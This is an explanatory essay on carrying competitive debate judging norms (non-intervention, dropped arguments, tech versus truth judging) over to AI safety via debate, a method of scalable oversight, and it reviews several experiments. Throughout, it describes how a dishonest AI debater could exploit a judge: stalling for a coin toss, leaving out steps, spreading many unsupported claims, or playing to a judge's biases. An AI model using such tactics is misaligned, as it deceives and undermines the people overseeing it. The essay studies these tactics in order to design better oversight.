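# Transferring competitive debate judging norms to AI safety via debate

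## What does a debate judge decide, in a tournament and in AI safety?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems debate a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, usually a human, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict to find the correct answer, or as the reward in training, so that the systems learn that being honest helps them win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

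American colleges have debated each other since at least the 1890s, and tournament judges have developed many norms, meaning rules and shared expectations about how to reach a verdict. Some of these norms might be useful in AI debate, but a tournament judge decides who debated better, while an AI debate needs a judge who can work out who is right. A norm that helps with the first task may not help with the second, or may make it harder.

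### Two kinds of tournament round

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over a resolution, a sentence proposing that the government do something. The high school resolution for 2026–27 is that the US federal government should establish national health insurance. The affirmative team defends the resolution and the negative team attacks it. The National Debate Tournament is one of the main college championships. Under its *Standing Rules* (2026), a round opens with four "constructive" speeches of up to nine minutes each, in which the teams take turns laying out their cases. After each speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for up to three minutes. Four rebuttals of up to six minutes each follow, and the affirmative speaks last. Each team gets ten minutes of preparation time to use as it likes during the round. The judge mostly listens and takes notes in columns,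 one per speech, so that each argument sits beside the reply to it.

Then the judge fills in a ballot. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014), a high school form, has boxes for an affirmative or negative win, and spaces for the judge's reasons and a score between 18 and 30 for each speaker. Another box, marked "low-point win", is for the unusual case where the winning team earned fewer speaker points than the losing team. The form therefore separates winning the argument from speaking well, and it has no box for whether the resolution is true.

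British Parliamentary debate, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships, is quite different. The championships' *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior judges first compiled for the 2015 event, describes a round with four teams of two. Two teams argue for the motion and two against. They learn the motion fifteen minutes beforehand and prepare without coaches or the internet. Each debater gives one seven-minute speech, during which opponents may offer a brief question or comment. A panel of judges then ranks the teams from first to fourth, by consensus if it can reach one in about fifteen minutes and by majority vote otherwise. First place earns three points and last place none, and the rules allow no ties.

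The two teams on the same side compete with each other as well as with the other side. The second government team has to add something to the first team's case without contradicting it, and the panel might rank one of them first and the other last, with both opposition teams in between. Such a ranking doesn't establish whether the motion was a good idea, and the panel never had to decide that.

In policy debate, too, a ballot is a finding about who debated better in a particular room. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), every team argues both sides of the resolution over the course of a tournament. Judges in dozens of rooms may hear the same resolution on the same afternoon, and some will vote affirmative while others vote negative. People accept these split results, which would be contradictory if the ballots were findings about health insurance.

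### What tournaments want from their norms

At the world championships, a team wins by being persuasive about what its side has to prove, within the rules. Judges are supposed to assess persuasiveness by looking for reasons and imagining themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who doesn't fall for sophistry. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate* similarly advises new judges that debates are "fundamentally about persuasion" but that their own views on the topic should stay out of the decision. Judges who reward good reasons will often reward true claims as a side effect, because a true claim is often easier to support with good reasons than a false one.

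Most of the norms have another purpose, usually fairness between the teams. The world championships' manual compares debating to football, where a player who carries the ball into the goal in his hands hasn't scored. Similarly, a debater who hands the judges a brilliant essay gets no credit for it, even if it would have convinced them, because the other teams had only seven minutes of speech. Fairness also explains why judges step aside from some rounds. Under the association's *Judge Instructions and Guidelines*, a judge who has coached a student's school during the same academic year must not judge that student, whether or not the connection would have affected the vote.

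Judging also needs to be predictable. Before the 2015 manual, the world championships had no single authoritative account of how to judge, so judges relied on intuition and the customs of their home circuit, and new teams without experienced coaches had to guess what would win. Debating is also meant to teach. The high school ballot asks for a written justification addressed to the debaters and their coaches, and judges also comment on what each side could do better next time. An explanation that helps a debater improve serves this purpose even if the policy the debater argued for would be disastrous.

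Tournaments directly enforce one kind of truth, the accuracy of quotations. Under the association's high school rules, a debater who adds or deletes words in a source in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion loses the round if the opponent makes a formal accusation and the judge upholds it. If the accusation fails, the accuser loses instead. The rule covers only whether the author wrote the words, so the debaters still have to argue over whether the author was right.

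### The game that Irving and colleagues proposed

AI debate starts from a problem about supervision. Developers can train a system on human approval as long as humans can recognise a good answer when they see one. On harder questions an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws. But the criticism might itself be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the reply might be wrong as well. Irving and colleagues followed this to its natural end, which is a debate:

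1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one system's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing", which would be a strange criterion on a tournament ballot. Developers would then improve the debaters through self-play, where copies of one system compete against each other, as earlier programs did to learn Go. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, because it has learned to give answers that would survive an attack.

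Unlike tournament debaters, these systems also choose what to defend. If Alice opens with the right answer, Bob can agree with her, and no rule requires either of them to lie.

All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, then between equally able debaters, the one defending the correct answer should win more often. They hope both debaters would then settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by switching to lies. They offer some evidence for the claim but treat it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and experiments with skilled debaters have since tested it.

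### Alaska or Bali

The main example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for the trip. The judge hadn't thought of that and switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, the judge chooses Bali.

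The judge could have stopped after the opening answers, quite sure about Bali, or after Alice's objection, quite sure about Alaska. In both cases the confidence would have come from not knowing about passports. The debate should therefore continue until one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind and gives up, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner. Alice also can't save her case by proposing Hawaii instead, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and a debater who switches answers has conceded.

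*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) sketches some of the many other ways the debate could have gone. Alice could have objected that Bali is too hot, Bob could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice could have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob could have pointed out that it's January. They could also have argued about costs and jet lag. Bali is the right answer because of the whole branching tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large for any judge to read.

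But a judge can read one path through it, and that path is informative because the debaters chose it while trying to win. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so her defeat on passports is evidence that she would also have lost on heat or cost. In the same way, an amateur can compare two Go professionals by watching them play one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks the one fatal objection to Bali, Bali will look better than it is.

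This is also why an AI debate can be short. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters are penalized for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, whereas in their game a debater need only expose a flaw in one argument, even if the opponent made several. Without that difference, the two sides would have to argue through the whole tree.

### How a weak judge settles a hard question

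Irving and colleagues support the holiday story with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with a simple, fast program H that reads a text and returns yes or no. On its own, H can settle a question q only if it is easy, meaning that it belongs to the class theorists call P. If a powerful system gives H a worked solution x to check, H can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify, as with a completed sudoku.

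Adding an opponent gives a debate of two moves. The first player wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is some statement x such that, whatever objection y the opponent raises, H still comes down on the first player's side. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the length of the question (polynomially, in the technical term), then perfect play lets the same simple judge settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomically long time.

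The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows why this works. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000. The true figure is 168, but the judge doesn't know that. Alice must now say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above. Her figures have to add up to 170, so at least one of them must be false, and Bob, who knows the primes as well as she does, points to it. Alice then has to divide that half, and Bob again picks a false part. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number, say 91, is prime. Alice claims it is, but the judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob.

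If Alice had said 168, Bob could only have challenged counts that were true, and she would have defended them successfully down to the last number. So her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. The judge did nothing harder than some addition and one division. The saving grows very quickly with the size of the problem. For a range of 2^100 numbers, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, a hundred rounds are enough.

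Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, so it gives limited reassurance about debates in ordinary language. A counting problem splits cleanly into parts, and if the total is false, at least one part must be false too. But a case built from several pieces of weak evidence may contain no single false step for an opponent to identify, and some concepts are hard to divide into pieces that a layperson can check. A human judge, unlike the program H, can also get tired or favour a side. She has to get the last small step right and accept it even when the loser sounded more impressive. Norms matter here because they can guide how she judges.

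### When the verdict is the reward

Student debaters adapt to their judges too, but they also have a conscience, and teachers who would be unhappy to see them win with a trick. The AI debaters that Irving and Askell describe are trained only to win, so training rewards truthful arguments only so far as the judge's verdicts track the truth. If the judge can be fooled by a certain fallacy, training will tend to produce debaters that use it. Irving and Askell therefore think of debate as an amplifier. With a strong judge, it would remove biases and add reasoning power, but it would make a weak judge's weaknesses worse. They suspect that there is a threshold of judging ability between the two, but say that this is an intuition.

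Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. The model would then learn any consistent habit in the human verdicts and apply it to far more debates than the humans judged, which is another reason to get the norms right early.

"AI safety via debate" reports one machine experiment, which gives a sense of how much a single rule can matter. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, also a program, which saw only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit before play began, the honest player won 88.9% of games. When the liar could win through any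 wrong guess by the judge, and so could change its story during play, the honest player won 74.4%. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. This is a toy problem, and the players searched for good moves rather than learning over many games, but the images and the judge's training were the same under both rules.

Three questions help decide whether a tournament norm should carry over to AI debate: why tournaments have it, whether that reason still applies when the aim is a correct verdict, and what behavior it would reinforce in a debater trained to win. The third question is easy to forget because a rule can look harmless in any single debate and still reward the wrong behavior across a million of them.

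In a preliminary round of the National Debate Tournament, the judge has two hours and forty-five minutes from the official start to hand in a ballot naming one winner. If the judge is late, a coin toss decides the round and stands permanently as that judge's decision. This is sensible enough for a tournament, because the schedule has to move on and a coin favours neither team. But a judge who is trying to find the truth would do better to report that they couldn't tell, because a coin toss between two candidate answers is wrong half the time.

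The effect on training would be worse. A dishonest debater who expects to win one debate in five should try to tangle the argument until the judge runs out of time, since the coin raises its chances to one in two. Declaring the debate void would avoid the false verdict but keep some of the temptation, because a void result is still better than a loss. Irving and colleagues set a stricter rule for questions too hard to settle. A debater may plead ignorance, but the judge should reward the plea only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. The opponent can defeat the plea by showing that the question has an answer.

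## Should the judge keep their own knowledge out of the verdict?

Most tournaments expect a judge to decide on what the debaters said and to set aside her own knowledge, opinions and arguments, even if she knows something that would settle which side is right when the speeches don't. Debaters call this norm non-intervention. The manual of the World Universities Debating Championships defends it as a matter of fairness, because if judges voted on their own beliefs, the outcome would depend as much on who was judging as on how the teams debated.

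Fairness to the debaters matters much less in AI debate, where the aim is to get the answer right. But the norm might still be useful because a judge's beliefs can be false.

### What tournament judges may know

The strictest kind of judge, called "tabula rasa" (blank slate), tries to set aside all prior beliefs about the topic. Even this judge needs language, some arithmetic and basic logic to follow a speech.

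The "ordinary intelligent voter" of the world championships knows rather more. This imaginary person reads newspapers often and in depth but never technical journals, and has no settled view on the motion. The judge may therefore use the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, but not the details of Iraqi troop movements. An economist on the panel can't give a speaker credit for merely mentioning the Laffer curve (the idea that tax rates above some level bring in less revenue), because the voter wouldn't know what it meant.

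The imaginary voter relies on what the debaters present unless it patently contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. Even then, if nobody rebuts a seriously implausible argument, the judge can give it very little weight but can't disregard it. This wording comes from the original text of the manual, which the WUDC organisers overhauled in 2021 and amended again for the 2026 championship in Sofia. Judge training for the WSDC, the world championship for school teams, uses the same voter.

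Bryce Piotrowski, who directs a school debate programme in the United States, wants judges in Public Forum, a high school debate format, to be more demanding. His essay for the National Debate Coaches Association, *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* (2026), defends intervention in a format where "interventionist" is among the worst things to call a judge. He thinks a judge should be a critic of argument, who asks whether a team has made an argument at all before asking whether the other team answered it.

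Part of this disagreement is about the word "intervention", which covers at least three things. Suppose a debater says that a new dam will flood a village. A judge uses her own facts if she rejects the claim because she knows the village stands on a hill. She supplies an argument if she counts the loss of farmland against the dam when nobody mentioned farmland. She refuses credit to an incomplete argument if she sets the claim aside because the debater never explained how the water would reach the village. Piotrowski defends only the third kind. He agrees with those he criticises that judges shouldn't insert their own opinions or invent reasons for a team.

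### Data centres and extinction

His main example is a round in which the affirmative team argues, without reading any evidence, that hyperscale data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause extinction. The team adds that extinction outweighs everything else because it would deprive trillions of future people of happiness. The negative team never replies to any of this but is otherwise winning. A judge who votes negative has intervened, by the definition common in Public Forum, while one who votes affirmative has rewarded a terrible argument for the sake of neutrality.

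For readers who would still vote affirmative, Piotrowski shortens the argument, first to "Hyperscale data centers destroy the environment because water – extinction!" and then to "Data centers → extinction!" Every reasonable judge stops counting this as an argument at some point, though judges differ on where.

For him, a complete argument has a claim, a warrant (the reason for believing it) and an impact (why it matters), and he must be able to explain it back to the debaters without adding any reasoning of his own. If he can't, he won't vote on it.

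The example does show that no judge merely records what people say, but the line is harder to draw than Piotrowski suggests. The full version of the argument has a warrant, "because they use so much water", but it doesn't explain how heavy water use would ruin the environment or how that would kill everyone. "The street is wet because it rained" also skips some steps, and no judge would object, because everyone knows how rain wets a street. So a judge has to use at least some of her own knowledge of the world to notice that a step is missing and refuse the argument credit.

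Piotrowski says he worries about what debaters learn, not about false claims. At a major 2026 tournament, he heard a team use fragments such as "Increased artillery 17-fold" to support the claim that Russia would expand a war across Europe. He complains that some judges fill such gaps themselves, by reading parts of the evidence that the debater skipped or by drawing on what they know about the topic. If fragments win, debaters will learn to write more of them.

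This worry applies to AI debate almost unchanged. A debater trained only to win will leave out whatever the judge is willing to fill in, and a dishonest debater gains the most from doing so. If it has to spell out each step, it must make more statements that its opponent can attack. An honest debater usually loses little by being asked for a missing step, because that step usually exists. In the prime-counting game, a judge who gave Alice credit for the total of 170 without making her break it down would never have reached the false claim about 91.

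A truth-seeking judge shouldn't conclude that a claim is false just because the debater failed to support it, though. A sound argument about cryptography may look incomplete to her because it contains steps she can't follow, however well the debater explains them. People also often give bad reasons for true claims. A tournament judge only has to deny the team credit for an unsupported claim, but the judge of an AI debate should treat the claim as still open.

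### A judge with nothing to check

A judge's use of their own factual knowledge is the form of intervention that tournaments most clearly discourage, but AI debate can't work without it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin flip whose result is shown to both debaters but not to the judge. Irving and Askell say that nobody can usefully debate how the coin landed.

Suppose the coin shows heads. The honest debater says that she saw it clearly and that her opponent is lying. If the coin had shown tails, a dishonest debater could have said the same words. Nothing in the transcript depends on the coin, so the judge will be right half the time, no matter how long the debate lasts or how carefully she sets aside her opinions.

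One small fact can be enough to change this. In Irving and Askell's prototype game, two people see a picture of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They talk and draw rectangles on the picture, and at the end each may reveal one pixel, the only part of the debate that can't be a lie. In their sample game, Red says the animal is a dog and marks a long floppy ear. Blue says it is a cat and marks a part of the same ear that looks pointed. Red answers that a cat's head would then have to be next to it, where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the whole rectangle is one colour, and Blue resigns.

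The debaters have narrowed a question about a whole picture to one about a tiny patch of it. The honest debater usually won in informal play, though Irving and Askell warn that this might not hold for AI debaters.

Every AI debate has to end in something the judge can check for herself, such as a calculation, a quotation she can look up, or a fact she recognises once someone points it out. She therefore has to use some of her own knowledge. She can't check a claim about 91 divided by 7, for example, if she refuses to do the division.

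A judge can't easily tell her knowledge from her prejudices, and debate can make the prejudices worse. Irving and Askell imagine a judge with an ethical bias who accepts any statement that reinforces it, so a debater's best strategy is to make such statements. If the judge is biased but willing to adjust, an honest debater can win by pointing out the bias.

They suggest testing this on hiring. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either White or African American. With otherwise identical résumés, the name significantly changed the chance of a response. In a debate about whether to call an applicant back, someone would have to argue from the name out loud, and at least some judges might find that argument obviously racist. Non-intervention could help here because a judge who may count only stated reasons can't quietly count the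 name, although a clever debater might find a more respectable-sounding substitute.

### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried AI debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The claims were quite specific, so someone who believes in masks might still not know whether homemade cloth ones block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

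Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. For comparison, in the consultancy sessions a single copy argued for an answer that had an even chance of being right. After each session, the judge answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after, over 448 sessions of each type.

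| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points (not statistically significant) among sceptical judges. The lead was bigger among mainstream judges mostly because consultancy made them worse.

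Mainstream judges in the consultancy sessions would have done better to trust what they already knew. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended up wrong in about 60% of sessions. Having an opponent argue the other side helped a great deal. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions.

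Debate was worse at correcting confident mistakes than tentative ones. Judges who began with a wrong answer and confidence of 40 or below switched to the right answer in 61.5% of debates, but those who began wrong with confidence above 70 switched in only a third. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

The judges also remained overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25.

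The study has some evidence, only from model judges, on whether debaters who know a judge's opinions exploit them. When GPT-4o played judges with the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, it was right in 78.5% of debates if the debaters knew those beliefs and 77.3% if they didn't. Without an assigned persona, it was right in 69.8%. Adapting to the judge therefore did no visible harm, but these debaters were prompted rather than trained to win. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of 2026, which might be better at correcting a judge's prejudices or at exploiting them.

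None of this directly tests non-intervention, because no group of judges was told to set their beliefs aside. An experiment that added such a group would be fairly cheap to run.

### Arguments that nobody made

Suppose the judge in the holiday debate remembers that she suffers badly from jet lag, which Alice never brought up. If she counts this against Bali after the debate, as seems natural, she counts an objection without hearing the answer to it. The tree of possible debates that Irving and Askell draw includes two answers, that medication can help and that the trip is long enough to adjust. A skilled Alice would have known about these and chosen the passport objection because it looked stronger.

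If both debaters play perfectly, an argument that neither of them made would not have changed the result. This is a better reason for a judge not to supply arguments than tournament judges have. Student debaters often miss good points, and their judges have to ignore those points out of fairness.

That reason no longer holds when the debaters are weak. If a debater overlooked jet lag, its silence isn't evidence of how much jet lag matters. Irving and Askell accept that answers will get worse if debaters can't think of the important arguments. They hope only that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are well matched. Every debater is weak early in training, and even a strong one may not know how the judge felt after her last long flight.

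The answer also depends on what the verdict is for. Someone about to book a holiday would be silly to ignore a real objection because Alice forgot it. But if the verdict is a training reward, giving Alice the win rewards her for an argument she didn't make. She may learn to hint vaguely and let the judge complete the argument, which is what Piotrowski sees in Public Forum. The judge could keep two records, one of what she believes and one of who earned the reward. It would often be simpler for her to mention the jet lag while the debaters can still answer.

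### Asking instead of deciding

Irving and Askell learned how useful questions can be from a few informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, two experts, one honest and one lying, argued about whether PP and BPP are probably equal. Both are classes of problems that computers can solve with the help of random coin flips. Roughly, a BPP method must be right well over half the time, while a PP method need only be right more than half the time. The experts could cite a short piece of a definition on Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question.

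To avoid giving the lie away through tone or hesitation, the experts wrote out the debate with very little input from the layperson who was present, then showed the transcript to several others. Even the layperson in the room, who had misunderstood the question, believed the liar. The honest expert didn't realize this and so never cleared up the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to do. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to new judges.

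The silent layperson followed the norm of non-intervention quite well, but their misunderstanding still shaped the verdict. When a judge asks a question, both debaters can see the belief behind it and respond. The honest debater can build on the belief if it is true, and one of them has a reason to correct it if it is false.

A judge can also ask a question that supplies a missing step in a debater's argument. "Won't the data centres drain the rivers that cities drink from?" does this, whereas "How does using water lead to extinction?" leaves the debater to provide the step. Irving and Askell note that a judge in the picture game could ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. A human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, so the judge would pick the honest player. An AI system might not have that difficulty, so the experiment would reveal little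 about debate.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) has a narrower version of this, with a language model as the judge. After each turn, the judge either ends the debate or continues it and briefly explains what information it still lacks. Its instructions are to use as few rounds as it can without losing much accuracy. The judge's stated goal at the start is to determine which answer is correct, but in the last round it must say which debater's argument was "more convincing to you". These are different questions, and careful instructions would include only the first.

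### A best guess or a fixed rule

The judge described so far tries to work out which answer is true and votes for it. In 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that this may be a poor way to train debaters.

Suppose training has gone well, so that the first debater nearly always gives the right answer and the second, which has to give a different one, is nearly always wrong. A judge who knows this and votes for her best guess will side with the first debater before either has argued. Any criticism from the second is probably a lie, and even if it exposes a real mistake, the mistake may not affect the answer. The first debater then has no reason to explain itself, since every extra statement gives its opponent something to attack. The judge's trust also removes the incentive that made the first debater honest, because a false answer would win too.

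Early in training, the opposite problem arises. If the task is to add up a long list and the judge can add only two numbers at a time, a good debater would split the list in half and state the sum of each half, so that its opponent could challenge one of them. But the judge has no reason yet to believe what either debater says about the halves, so the debater earns no reward for this helpful move.

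Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, answered that the judge's conclusions should depend on how much of the debate is left. With no steps left, she makes her best guess from what is in front of her. With N + 1 steps left and no challenge from either side, she assumes that each statement could have survived a further N steps of debate. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they spend the remaining steps on it. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of 2019, the judge then decided the debate on that claim alone, but by the time of the exchange OpenAI had changed the rules so that the debaters returned to the original question afterwards. A debater that gives reasons its opponent won't challenge should therefore beat one that gives none.

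The prime-counting judge follows a rule of this sort. When she finds that 91 is 7 times 13, she directly learns only that 91 isn't prime. The error counts against Alice's total of 170 because Alice had every chance to defend that total with true figures but ended up defending a false figure.

Christiano conceded that the assumption is false at the beginning of training, when debaters fail to challenge bad statements. He called the question of how much a judge may infer from N steps an open research problem. He also thought that if debate works, the rule and an honest best guess will eventually give the same verdict. This seems right, but it assumes that debate works, which is what Demski was asking about. Hiding which debater answered first would deal with part of the puzzle more simply, because the judge would no longer know in advance whom to trust.

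*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for settling on a rule beforehand. The judge in its example is a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. She can't study them all, so she asks two economists, one on each side, for four examples each. She checks all eight, and an economist who submits a false example loses at once.

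Suppose one economist has 32 genuine examples to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing by checking them. But she could announce in advance that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names. Although the number of letters has nothing to do with wages, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit.

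Heckett and Conitzer then construct a much better rule:

1. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32, but only 70 ways to choose four from 8.
2. Before the debate, the politician highlights possible sets of four at random, each with a probability of about 0.0045, and publishes the list. On average the better-supplied economist will have about 162 highlighted sets available, and the other about 0.3.
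3. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted sets, a coin flip in advance fixes which one wins.
4. Usually the weaker side has no highlighted set and loses. If it has one, each of the stronger side's 162 or so has an even chance of beating it, so almost certainly at least one does.

The politician picks the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time, but only if each economist knows what evidence the other has, so that the stronger one can choose a set that wins. If they don't know, the politician can rank all possible sets at random and give the win to the economist whose set ranks higher. The chance of error is then 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%.

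A judge who only read the eight examples and made her best guess would have had no reason to prefer either side. The announced rule gives her information that the examples don't contain, because it tests how much choice each economist had. The rule doesn't make her a blank slate, though, since she still has to check every example herself.

Such a rule would be hard to use in a real debate. Written out in full, this one needs a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Calculating how often a given rule will fail is fairly quick relative to the size of the description, but deciding whether any perfect rule exists is NP-complete. The method also assumes that the judge can verify each argument and that the side she wants to pick has more of them. If the wrong side has 32 true but misleading examples, the same rule will choose it 99.99% of the time.

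## Should a claim that nobody answers count as true?

In the holiday debate, the judge chooses Bali if Alice has no answer to Bob's claim that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't check the claim herself, but relies on Alice, who wants to win, to object if it's wrong.

Tournament judges routinely treat unanswered claims as true. They call an argument "dropped" if the other side had the chance to answer it and didn't. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for judges at an American tournament, gives the norm in its strongest form, saying that a dropped argument "is automatically considered true, even if you personally disagree with it". Debaters have to answer an argument at the first opportunity and can't come back to it later. The guide's reason is that students don't choose the topic or their side, so it is their opponents' job to point out mistakes.

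A team that drops an argument loses only that argument. To win the debate with it, the other team must still repeat it in every later speech and show that it matters more than the arguments its opponents are winning.

The norm at the World Universities Debating Championships is weaker, because judges give a seriously implausible claim very little credit even if nobody rebuts it. They assess an argument by the reasons behind it, how much its conclusion matters and how well it stood up to any replies, and they give no credit for the number of arguments a speaker makes.

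### Tech judges and truth judges

American debaters describe judges as "tech" (technical) or "truth". A purely tech judge decides from her notes of the round, so she treats a conceded argument as true even if it is obviously wrong. A purely truth judge decides by what she thinks is correct, and may ignore a conceded argument she believes is false. An essay on the blog of DebateDrills, a debate coaching company, rejects both extremes.

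If tech judges will vote for a claim with no reason behind it, debaters can read out lists of such claims until the opponent misses one. The essay's example is "Vote aff because the sky is blue". Such claims take no research, and they give the opponent no reasoning to refute. If each team misses one of the other team's claims, the judge has no way to choose between them. Pure truth judging has the opposite fault, because debaters could just announce their positions and let the judge pick the one she already believes.

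The essay's remedy, like Piotrowski's, is to refuse credit to incomplete arguments, including some that sound complete. For example, an affirmative debater might claim the right to choose the framework for judging the round because the negative has more time to argue about it. The negative may indeed have more time, but the debater hasn't explained why choosing the framework is the right way to make up for it.

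The essay also argues that judges should reject arguments whose warrants are plainly false. Its example is a debater who insists that "USFG", the usual abbreviation for the US federal government, means the United States Facetors Guild, which obviously can't abolish a nuclear arsenal. The essay adds that if a judge finds it hard to tell whether an argument is false, the argument probably shouldn't be winning rounds anyway. AI debate can't work that way, because it is meant for claims that the judge finds hard to assess.

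### More arguments than anyone can answer

The strong norm also rewards spreading, speaking very fast to make more arguments than the opponent has time to answer. Spreading works because a claim usually takes less time to make than to refute. If one debater makes 40 claims and the other has time to answer 10, the remaining 30 count as true for the round, whatever their merits.

Spreading gains a team little at the world championships, because judges there can't credit speech that is too fast to follow and don't score teams by the number of arguments they make. AI debaters that write can make many claims without being fast. They only need to keep each claim short, which is easy for a dishonest debater because it doesn't have to find any evidence.

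Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by letting a debater win by exposing a single flaw, so a debater who makes 40 claims gives the opponent 40 chances to win. Under this rule, an opponent who attacks claim 17 and ignores the rest hasn't conceded the rest, and may just have picked the easiest target. Policy debate has begun to attract interest as a model for AI debate, for instance in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). A developer who borrowed its format, including the strong norm that unanswered claims count as true, would lose the protection of the single-flaw rule.

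### How AI debate relies on silence

AI debate, though, depends on accepting some claims that nobody answers. If Alice gives the true counts in the prime-counting game and Bob challenges the one for the lower half, the judge never examines the one for the upper half. The judge accepts that count because Bob didn't challenge it, and he would have gained by doing so if it were false. By the end of the game, the judge has checked one number out of a thousand.

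Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much a judge can leave unchecked when unanswered claims count as true. Alice writes down every step of a long calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, checks only that step, and accepts the rest on trust. If the calculation consists of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation, and three for its result and two inputs.

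There is a proof that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater never misses an opponent's mistake.

### The rules OpenAI tried

Real debaters do miss mistakes. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set out the rules that they had developed at OpenAI by the end of 2019, including what a judge should make of a missing objection. One debater is honest and the other isn't, and a round goes as follows:

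1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge has to decide whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added.
2. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four smaller claims. They have 250 characters each.
3. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can be to one claim or to the way the claims fit together.
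4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
5. If any objection is still in dispute, the next round is about that objection alone. If there are several, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, to be on the safe side.
6. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

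In their example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and in the round after that, whether there are two or one "between 5 and 10". There are two if "between" includes 5, but then the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice.

The rules allow cross-examination to stop a debater from switching between the two meanings. The honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, when the opponent could not yet know which claim would be challenged, and show the judge the answer.

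If the debaters concede every objection before the rounds run out, the judge has to interpret their silence. The researchers tell her to assume that she would probably have accepted any conceded objection after a full debate, and that no other claim has an obvious objection she would probably have accepted. She can take anything both debaters agree on as true, because she is told to assume that one of them never lies.

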